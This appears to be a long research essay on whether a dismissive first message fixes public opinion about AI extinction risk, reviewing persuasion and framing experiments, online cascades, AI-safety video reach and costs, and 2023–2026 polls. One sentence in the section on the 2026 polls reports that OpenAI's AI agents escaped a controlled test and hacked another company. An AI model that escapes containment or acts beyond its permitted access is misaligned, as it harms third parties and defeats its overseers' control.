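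The influence of a first message also depends on how hard people think about it. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener (1994) gave students opposing messages on issues that would or wouldn't affect them personally. When the issue affected them, and they presumably thought about it carefully, the earlier message had more influence. When it didn't, the later one did. People who have thought an argument through have an opinion to defend when they hear the opposing one, while people who gave it little thought may barely remember it.

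In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that everyone heard the second speaker. In ordinary life, a person who has decided that AI doom is nonsense can skip the next video about it. A first impression might therefore last even if it would be easy to change, because the person never hears a second message.

### Competing frames

Klein and colleagues also repeated the most famous experiment on framing. Participants imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. They can choose a programme that will certainly save 200, or one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants get the same choice described by the number of deaths, so the certain option is that 400 people die. When Tversky and Kahneman first ran the experiment, 72% preferred the certain option when it was described as lives saved, and 22% when it was described as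 deaths. Klein and colleagues found the effect again in 31 of their 36 samples, but its overall size was 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original.

That is still a big effect for a change of wording, but each participant saw only one version. In politics, somebody usually offers the other version. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing frames on questions such as whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally, where one frame stressed free speech and the other public safety. Two strong frames tended to cancel each other out. Repeating a frame mattered less than its strength, meaning how persuasive other people had found it beforehand. A weak frame could backfire when a strong one opposed it.

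In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) then separated the frames in time. One topic was the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. People read statements stressing either its use against terrorists or its threat to civil liberties. Those who read both kinds together again ended up with about the same opinion as if they had read neither. But when people read the two kinds in separate sessions, most moved towards the one they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

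Some people did hold on to the first frame. Chong and Druckman had asked one group to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and another to rate how dynamic the wording was. The people who judged the law as they read kept their opinion and gave the earlier statements more weight, while those who judged the wording went with the latest statements. Both groups had read the same words, so what lasted was the opinion some people formed while reading, not the first frame itself. This fits what Haugtvedt and Wegener found by a different method.

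For AI, a frame such as "talk of extinction is marketing" will probably last longest with people who used it to form a judgment. Arguing about it with friends or posting a comment agreeing with it is equivalent to rating each statement, while finding the presenter funny is closer to rating the wording.

### False beliefs and advance warnings

First impressions would do more lasting damage if they planted false beliefs that people kept using after learning they were false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet was empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or the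 gas when asked why there was so much smoke.

The effect replicates well, but the influence left after a correction is usually small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections didn't quite remove the influence of the false information. The remaining correlation was about 0.05, where 0.1 already counts as small. Corrections worked less well if people had heard the falsehood repeatedly, if it came from a source they trusted, or if the correction took a long time to arrive. All three are likely in a public debate, so the laboratory average probably understates the influence that remains there. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the falsehood, but campaigners can't arrange that.

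Johnson and Seifert found that the best way to stop people blaming the paint and gas was to give them another explanation of the fire, such as evidence of arson. A bare denial leaves the fire unexplained, so readers fall back on the only explanation they have. The same probably goes for the belief that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products or to get rules written in their favour. Someone told only that "it isn't hype" is left wondering why a company would call its own product dangerous. It would be better to point out that many of the people giving the warning don't work for the companies and have nothing to sell. It would also be honest to admit that some companies may gain from the talk of danger, since having a motive to say something doesn't make it false.

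A speaker who reaches people before a misleading argument does can warn them about it. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people get a weakened form of the argument along with the answer to it. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) tested it on about 2,000 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. They asked people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Telling people that 97% agree raised their estimates by about 20 points. Showing them a misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of scientists who disagree, lowered the estimates by 9 points. People who saw both ended up almost where they started, so the petition cancelled nearly all the benefit of the true message. People who were also warned beforehand, in general terms, that some groups try to mislead the public kept about 6 of the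 20 points. Those who also got a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition kept about 13.

Van der Linden and colleagues measured this protection within a single session. Rakoen Maertens, Frederik Anseel and van der Linden (2020), in *Combatting Climate Change Misinformation*, found that it lasted at least a week, though in a much smaller sample. Neither study shows that one warning will protect a listener for years.

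Warnings can also make people suspicious of everything. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on online games that teach players to spot fake news. They found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including the true ones. A campaigner who tells people to distrust whatever they hear from AI companies could likewise make them doubt true claims. For honest outreach, it is much better to name a particular bad argument and explain what is wrong with it. For example, a campaigner could say, "Some people will tell you that the companies made this up. Here is who else is worried," which gives listeners something they can check.

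Those who dismiss extinction risk can issue warnings too, and some of the dismissals that Kross described already work this way. A presenter who says "they will tell you that it might kill everyone, because that's how they sell it" gives viewers more than a first impression. He gives them an answer to Kross's message before they hear it, and when they do hear it, the message will seem to confirm what he said. Of the effects discussed here, this is the closest to what the pessimists fear. But it depends on a claim about who is warning about extinction, so it should work less well against a speaker with no connection to the industry.

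### If the first message was a dismissive video

Someone might first learn about AI risk from a ten-minute comedy video that calls it a marketing stunt. The experiments above give some idea of the disadvantage an honest campaigner would then have in trying to persuade her. Applying them here is an extrapolation, because none of them was about AI and many used American students.

If she half-watched the video two months ago and hasn't thought about it since, he is at little disadvantage. The frame has probably faded, she has no opinion to defend, and if he reaches her shortly before she has to decide something, being second is more likely to help him than hurt him. If she laughed, agreed, repeated the joke at work and formed a firm opinion of "doomers", he will have to deal with the claim about marketing before he says anything else, and probably more than once. She will be even harder to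 persuade if she has seen that everyone else in the comments agrees with the video, or if she thinks people on her political side believe it.

If she never hears a rival message, none of this matters, and she is left with the video's view. Kross was right to worry about people who take their whole view of a subject from the first segment they see, but for many of them the problem may be that they never see another.

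The first premise of the pessimistic argument is therefore too strong as a claim about individuals. A first message fixes the opinions of some people, mostly those who cared enough to reach a verdict on it. The people Dexsin knew had already argued about AI and chosen a side, so their opinions are probably hard to change. The busy, uninterested people Kross wanted to reach probably haven't retained whatever they heard first, but they are no more likely to retain his message. If a campaign reaches them once and then doesn't contact them again for a year, they will probably forget it as thoroughly as they forgot the video.

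## How messages and early reactions spread online

The experiments on anchoring and message order mostly tested people alone, but people who watch a video online can also see its likes and comments. Even if a first message fades from each person's memory, it could last in a crowd if each newcomer copies the people who came before.

### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

In an opinion cascade, people adopt a view because earlier people did, so a few early choices decide the outcome. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone involved is sensible and honest.

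Suppose people take turns answering a question aloud, and the question has two possible answers. Each person has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. Each hears the earlier answers, but not the reasons for them, and tosses a coin when both answers seem equally likely.

Anna goes first and follows her hunch. If Ben's hunch agrees with her answer, he repeats it. If it doesn't, he has one hunch on each side and tosses a coin. So if Anna is right, Ben is right too with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, and if she is wrong, he joins her in error with probability 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. That gives three possibilities:

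| Anna and Ben | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| They disagree | 1 − 0.48 − 0.28 | 0.24 |

If Anna and Ben agree, Carla should give the same answer, whatever her own hunch. If her hunch differs from theirs, Anna's answer cancels it out, and Ben's answer, which probably reflects his own hunch, gives her a reason to side with them. Dan learns nothing from Carla's answer, because she would have given it anyway, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. If Anna and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Carla is in the position Anna was in. Eventually a pair agrees, and the chance that their answer is wrong is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%.

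A crowd of thousands therefore does hardly better than Anna, who is wrong 40% of the time. If 101 of these people had voted in secret, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The crowd ends up wrong 81% of the time when Anna is wrong, but only 7% of the time when she is right. Someone who secretly planted a false first answer would therefore mislead the crowd 81% of the time. So Kross's worry about the first thing people hear could come true even if nobody clings to a first impression.

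But a cascade is fragile. A thousand matching answers contain only what Anna and Ben knew, and a listener who realises this will be only 63% confident in them. If one person then shares the evidence behind a contrary hunch, and not just their answer, the next person with the same hunch will go back to trusting it. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) found that cascades in laboratory games of this kind kept collapsing and forming again. Reversals usually went from the wrong answer to the right one.

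Unlike players in the game, people arguing about AI online give reasons as well as verdicts, which makes a wrong cascade easier to break. But the model assumes that private hunches are right more often than not, and nobody knows whether that is true of a layperson's hunches about extinction.

### What one early vote does

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of early reactions on a real website where readers could vote comments up or down, much like Reddit, according to MIT News. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave some comments a positive first vote and others a negative one, and left the rest alone.

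A positive first vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, so if 50 readers in a thousand would normally have done so, about 66 did. The advantage grew as later readers voted, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Readers did herd, but much less than in the model, where two matching answers determine all the later ones.

Negative first votes did no lasting damage on average. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers added negative votes of their own and others voted to correct the first one, and that these responses cancelled out in the long run. He and his colleagues also found little sign that the early votes had merely attracted a different sort of voter, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from a change in how people judged the comments.

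An honest comment about extinction could therefore recover from an early thumbs-down. But a sneering reply to it can also collect early thumbs-up, and their effect does last. MIT News reported that herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A story about extinction from AI could go under politics or IT, so the experiment doesn't settle whether readers would herd when rating comments on it. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence and did not take part in the experiment, asked whether the positive bias was peculiar to that site.

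### Songs in parallel worlds

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts had already run a more ambitious experiment for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between them had to come from chance and from people influencing one another.

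When people could see the counts, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. Judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th by that measure came first in one world and 40th in another. The influence was stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity than when it scattered them over a grid, so a platform's layout can strengthen or weaken a cascade.

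In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the favourites. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. If the same were true of arguments, a strong case for extinction risk could recover from a bad start, while a middling one might never recover.

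The results for songs may not apply to arguments, though, because no song is the correct one to download and nobody has to defend the choice afterwards. Votes for a comment are also weak evidence of what readers believe, since people vote for jokes, for their friends and for things they were glad somebody said, and most readers don't vote at all. None of these researchers asked participants weeks later what they believed.

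The song data suggest that popularity affects attention more than judgment. Coco Krumme and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that download counts influenced which songs people chose to play. Once people had played a song, the counts made little difference to whether they downloaded it. If the same is true of videos about AI, early popularity mostly affects which ones people watch. Other sociologists have used parallel worlds to study how an opinion becomes associated with one political party rather than the other. Their experiments measure something closer to belief than downloads are.

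So the premise that first messages fix opinion is too strong for crowds as well. Early reactions can give a message an advantage that has little to do with its merits, but in the experiments they mostly influenced the outcome without deciding it, and strong material sometimes overcame that influence.

### Broadcast or word of mouth

Kross thought that things usually "go viral" by broadcast. The popular idea is that they spread like a disease, with one person telling a few friends, who each tell a few more. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) checked which is more common by tracing about a billion cases of somebody posting a link to a news story, video, picture or petition on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012.

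Most links were not passed on. For every ten people who introduced a link, there were about three further posts in total. About 99% of all posts came from the people who introduced the links or their immediate followers. Only about one case in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, had found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including networked games and communication services.

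To study the rare successes, Goel and colleagues traced who got a link from whom and measured the average number of steps between any two people who posted it. The average is low when a link spreads by broadcast and high when it spreads by word of mouth. If 100 people all repost one celebrity, the average is about 2, because any two reposters are connected through the celebrity. If the same 101 people pass the link from one person to the next, the average is 34.

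For pictures and videos, the median was below 3 even among those with 10,000 or more posts, which is close to a pure broadcast. Petitions spread more from person to person, with a median between 7 and 8. The biggest news stories also stayed below 8. Successes of the same size ranged from near-pure broadcasts to long branching chains, but popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest broadcast.

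Kross was therefore mostly right, at least about Twitter in those years, although the broadcasters then were accounts with huge followings and he was thinking of recommendation algorithms. Either way, campaigners can't expect a good message to spread by itself from friend to friend, and they depend on whoever controls the large channels. A bad first message also spreads through these channels, so a popular presenter can give millions of people the same first impression in one evening.

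### How far the warnings have reached

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, came out on 16 September 2025. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks compare the book with its competitors over a short period, so they don't show how many people bought or finished it. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon had praised the book, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January 2026.

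Many people hear about a book without opening it, and some hear about it from its critics. The Japanese column *触媒としての人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence as a catalyst"; yomoyomo, 2026) discussed the book a month before the translation went on sale. The columnist prefers the view that AI is a normal technology and has little sympathy for "doomers". The column's readers encountered the science writer Adam Becker's complaint that the book's authors credit machines with a billionaire's appetite for power, along with the view that the book's argument can't be dismissed out of hand. Authors can't ensure that people hear their own case first, even when the publicity is going well.

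The column opens with a very blunt example of outreach, a video that Senator Bernie Sanders posted on his own channel in March 2026. In it, he talks to Yudkowsky, Soares and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Yudkowsky tells him that machines will eventually have no need of humans and will discard them. When Sanders asks what that means, Yudkowsky replies that it means everyone dies.

The best public data on videos comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and started a YouTube channel called AI in Context in 2025. The team hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first long video, a dramatic retelling of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and others wrote as a story. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) reports that the video had 8.9 million views by late December. The second video, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called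 itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million. Views lasted a little over nine minutes on average, about a third of the length of either video.

The team's figures fit Kross's idea of a broadcast. Links from outside YouTube brought only 4% of the traffic to the first video and 1.1% to the second, although the team thought people had shared the first one a lot in group chats. The other traffic includes searches and subscriptions as well as recommendations, so the figures don't prove that YouTube's algorithm brought most of the viewers. But the team noticed that people who were shown the first video later on YouTube were more likely to click on it than the early audience, many of whom came from a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. When Hank Green, a popular science presenter, told his followers to watch the second video twice, the team saw no obvious jump in views.

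The success of the first video is also a problem for Kross because he recommended a message that would survive small errors, whereas the video that people watched in large numbers told a detailed story. One commenter on the retrospective complained that viewers might finish the video without realising how much the forecast depends on guesses. Some commenters on YouTube called it too speculative. Of the people who pressed "like" or "dislike", 97.3% pressed "like", but that figure leaves out everyone who pressed neither, and a visible count of likes may encourage more likes.

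### What attention costs

Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by minutes watched per dollar of cost, including the value of the makers' unpaid time. The table gives plain viewer-minutes. The figures for the two videos are calculated from the watch hours and total costs in the 80,000 Hours retrospective, and the rest are Chen and Abramovitch's.

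| How the money is spent | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* video | about $160,000 | about 525 |
| "MechaHitler" video | about $174,000 | about 145 |
| Paying strangers the average world wage to watch | $6 an hour | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | $0.03 for 15 seconds | about 8 |
| A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl | $8 million | about 8 |

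Mox, a San Francisco venue, puts the figure for videos about AI safety at roughly 120 in a pitch for a fellowship that would train more people to make them. Mox has an incentive to give a high number, but this one is in line with the others.

Videos have delivered more viewer-minutes per dollar than advertisements, even though the advertising figures exclude the cost of making what is advertised. But the comparison favours videos that have already succeeded. If the *AI 2027* video had drawn 50,000 views, the top of the range its makers expected, it would have delivered about three viewer-minutes per dollar, less than an advertisement. Video-makers can't predict what their money will buy as well as advertisers can. Chen and Abramovitch also point out that their figures are averages, so they don't show what the next dollar would achieve.

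They then multiply the minutes by three scores, for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how much the evaluator agrees with that message. On this adjusted measure, good channels deliver 150 to 300 minutes per dollar. These scores are much less reliable than the minutes. Abramovitch based part of the audience score on asking about 50 people which creators they knew. He says in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* that about 46 of them were at two San Francisco gatherings. He particularly values viewers who might do technical research. That may be a sensible way to recruit researchers, but the non-voters Kross hoped to reach would get a low score.

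Even the basic data are disputed. In the same discussion, a creator who posts clips on TikTok said the estimate of his viewing time was about ten times too low. By his figure, each dollar bought 160 minutes of viewing instead of 18.

### Minutes watched and minds changed

View counts indicate a message's reach (how many people encounter it) but not its persuasiveness (how many think differently because of it). *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The 80,000 Hours team admits that it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. Its guesses at the value of an hour of viewing range from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour reading its website.

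If one view in a hundred of the *AI 2027* video permanently changed somebody's mind, that would be 89,000 people, at less than two dollars each. If it was one view in ten thousand, that would be 890 people, at about $180 each. The view count, watch hours and likes could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show the video to a random half of a group and compare the opinions of the two halves some weeks later.

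Persuasion on that scale would also be hard to see in national surveys. Even if all 8.9 million views had come from different American adults, the video would have reached only about 3% of the country's adults. It gained about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views. Many of the other viewers probably saw one film about the end of the world, heard no rebuttal, and then watched something else.

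## What the public has come to believe about extinction from AI

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned, while 25% are not concerned. Few would have said they were concerned if a dismissive first impression had taken hold across the country. But one poll can't show whether anybody changed their mind, and a differently worded question can produce a figure less than half as high.

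### The question with a history

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI are snapshots, so comparable opinion data over long periods is rare. On extinction, the best series comes from YouGov, a polling firm that questions a panel of online volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. It asks Americans "how concerned, if at all" they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked a very large sample in April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI research. It asked again within days and once more that November. YouGov (2025) gives two later results. The figure for the end of 2024 is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which describes a poll with the same wording, probably from the same series.

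| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |

Kross published his post in January 2024. Concern fell by seven points over the following year, more than chance usually produces between samples of this size, but by June 2025 it was back where it had been in November 2023. A pessimist could reasonably have taken the fall as a sign that the dismissive message was winning. If dismissal did cause the fall, its effect lasted a year or two. It may not have been the cause, because the open letter had dropped out of the news by 2024, and people tend to worry less about things they have stopped hearing about.

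There is only indirect evidence for 2026. Early in the year, 41% of the 2,177 people YouGov surveyed were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't mention AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern in September was far above its 2023 level among liberals and roughly unchanged among conservatives. The national figure has therefore probably passed 46%, unless moderates have become less concerned.

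Answers to two broader poll questions suggest that Americans' opinion of AI worsened mostly before the alarms of summer 2026. The share who told YouGov that AI would have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026 (YouGov 2026). Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had risen to 53% by September 2026, about the same as in March.

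### What the wording does

Polls taken within about three weeks in April 2023 got very different figures depending on the question. In YouGov's second poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 44% thought this was at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults and estimated that 22% of the public thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. When it asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

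A campaigner could truthfully quote the 46% and a sceptic the 4%. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" can mean that people think the outcome is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly be very concerned. Including a deadline in the question also lowers the figure, because it excludes people who think AI might wipe us out later, such as in the year 3000.

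YouGov also asked about eight other threats. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. 2% picked aliens and 16% picked AI, although 43% of a similar sample had expressed concern about AI two months before.

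Even naming a cause seems to raise concern. In the second poll of April 2023, before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. The figure for AI was higher, which makes no sense, because anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should also worry that the human race will end.

The order of the questions mattered less than critics had supposed. In its first poll, YouGov mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" before it asked about extinction. In the second, it asked about extinction first and got 46% again. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about the six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments in the question, 61% when it cited the open letter, and 60% when it also cited the letter's critics. About 333 people saw each version, so these differences could easily be due to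 chance.

### The polls of 2026

By September 2026 extinction from AI was a regular news story. Over the summer OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% said they had followed the news that the companies were calling for a slowdown.

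In the middle of that month, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, for Politico, how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the poll's details.

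| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| The risk is significant | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| The risk is moderate | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 13% | 16% |

Harris voters were more worried, but the same share of both camps thought humanity was almost certainly doomed. The camps differed more on what to do about the risk.

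The table also gives a rough idea of what the people Kross wanted to reach think. The share who didn't know whether to pause was higher in the whole sample than in either camp, so it must have been higher still among people who voted for neither candidate, most of whom presumably didn't vote. If they made up 40% of the sample and each camp 30%, about a third of them didn't know, and about 60% saw at least a moderate risk, roughly the same as among Trump voters. So non-voters seem to have heard of the danger, but many haven't decided what they want done.

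Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Politico summarized its result as 63% saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day". Neither Politico's summary nor the Common Dreams headline quite matches the answers. Politico's wording also fits people who see a low risk, since they too think it could happen, and people who see a moderate risk may not be afraid, as the headline says they are.

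Polls get lower figures when they ask whether extinction is likely or the risk is high. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters in the magazine's poll thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In October ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, which is usually more reliable than using volunteers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing inequality (54%).

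The table below lists the polls that asked about extinction in other ways, with the questions shortened. One of them, a British poll by YouGov, found that 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned.

| Date | Pollster or source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
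| August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | 16% included AI |
| December 2025 | YouGov | 1,287 UK adults | Are you concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity? | 75% concerned |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
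| 30 September 2026 (release) | Quinnipiac University | US adults | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| 9–13 October 2026 | Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The results are more consistent than they look. Ipsos's 33% is close to the 37% who told Public First that the risk was significant or destruction almost certain. Quinnipiac's 73% is close to the British 75%, and both questions were about a possible threat, which needn't end in extinction. The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 shouldn't be read as a 30-point rise. The results suggest that between a quarter and a third of Americans think extinction from AI is likely or the risk of it is high, and that another quarter to a third are uneasy about it when somebody brings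 it up.

It isn't clear what they are uneasy about, either. When Quinnipiac also asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about both, but that more worry about misuse by people. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking of a dictator with a new weapon, a reasonable fear but not the one Kross wanted to explain.

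Quinnipiac came close to testing Kross's request. It offered four opinions about what American AI companies should do, and 30% agreed that they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Another 47% preferred that they slow down. In the Politico poll, where the main choice was between pausing and continuing, 48% wanted a pause. Some people who would accept a pause over continuing at full speed evidently prefer a milder option when one is offered.

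### Believing it and acting on it

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both, or about 7% of those who expect extinction. The figures are rounded, so the real share could be several points higher or lower, but voters who expect extinction seem to be about as likely as other voters to treat AI as a leading issue.

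The title's "don't care" is unfair, since a voter who lists the cost of living and health care may well put AI third. Still, the result fits a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, which estimated that 72% of people worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than belief in extinction from AI did.

Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. His poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. YouGov's figures from April 2026 also fit his view. 61% of respondents thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their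 own lives a lot.

Climate change is another danger that many people believe in without voting on it. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* recalled a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that Europe's green parties had seen no great surge. But an issue can also suddenly become more important to voters. Jain's example is the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that this would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI matter to voters in the same way. The Argument finished its poll on 3 June 2026, before the news of that summer and autumn, so the 6% may already be out of date.

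This finding is more awkward for Kross than widespread disbelief would have been, because many people already think the danger is real. A campaign that raised the 27% to 40% but left the 6% unchanged would give politicians little reason to act.

### Sincere, but not trusted

Public First also asked about a claim close to the charge of industry hype that Kross described in 2024. Roughly two and a half years after Kross's post, about half of the Americans surveyed thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. There is no earlier result for the same question, so the 26% could have fallen from a much higher share or could still be rising.

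People can think that the leaders of AI companies are sincere in their warnings and still distrust them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. If 74% of Americans distrust these leaders and about half think their warnings are sincere, at least 24% must hold both opinions, though this estimate is rough because it combines two polls. Someone could believe that a leader is afraid of what he is building and, for that reason, not want him in charge of it. Quinnipiac also found that 86% think AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

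### Did the first impression last?

The American public as a whole did not come to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, though many people may well have heard a dismissive message first, as the pessimistic argument claims. Concern was high in the first of YouGov's polls, fell for a while and then recovered. Only about one person in four accepts the marketing explanation.

The warning itself may have been the first message that much of the public heard. The open letter had just been in the news when YouGov first asked its question. Similarly, in Britain, only 5% of people in 2016 put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden jump in the year when warnings from senior figures in the field made headlines. British worry about AI's effects in general was still growing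 in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. However, films about murderous robots had reached many people in both countries long before these warnings.

People who used AI often or claimed to know a great deal about it were more concerned about extinction than others. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. In the poll from the end of 2024, concern was 49% among people who claimed to know a great deal about AI and 36% overall. This is evidence against the idea that most of what attentive people heard was dismissive, since that should have made those who knew AI best the least concerned. Age may explain part of the pattern, because in 2023 people under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as people over 64, and the young probably use AI more.

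But first impressions could still be permanent for the people who have them. The 26% who call the warnings marketing may have heard that explanation first and stuck with it, while the newly worried may have had no opinion before. National totals would look the same if, instead, many people who had dismissed the warnings became worried and many who had been worried became less so.

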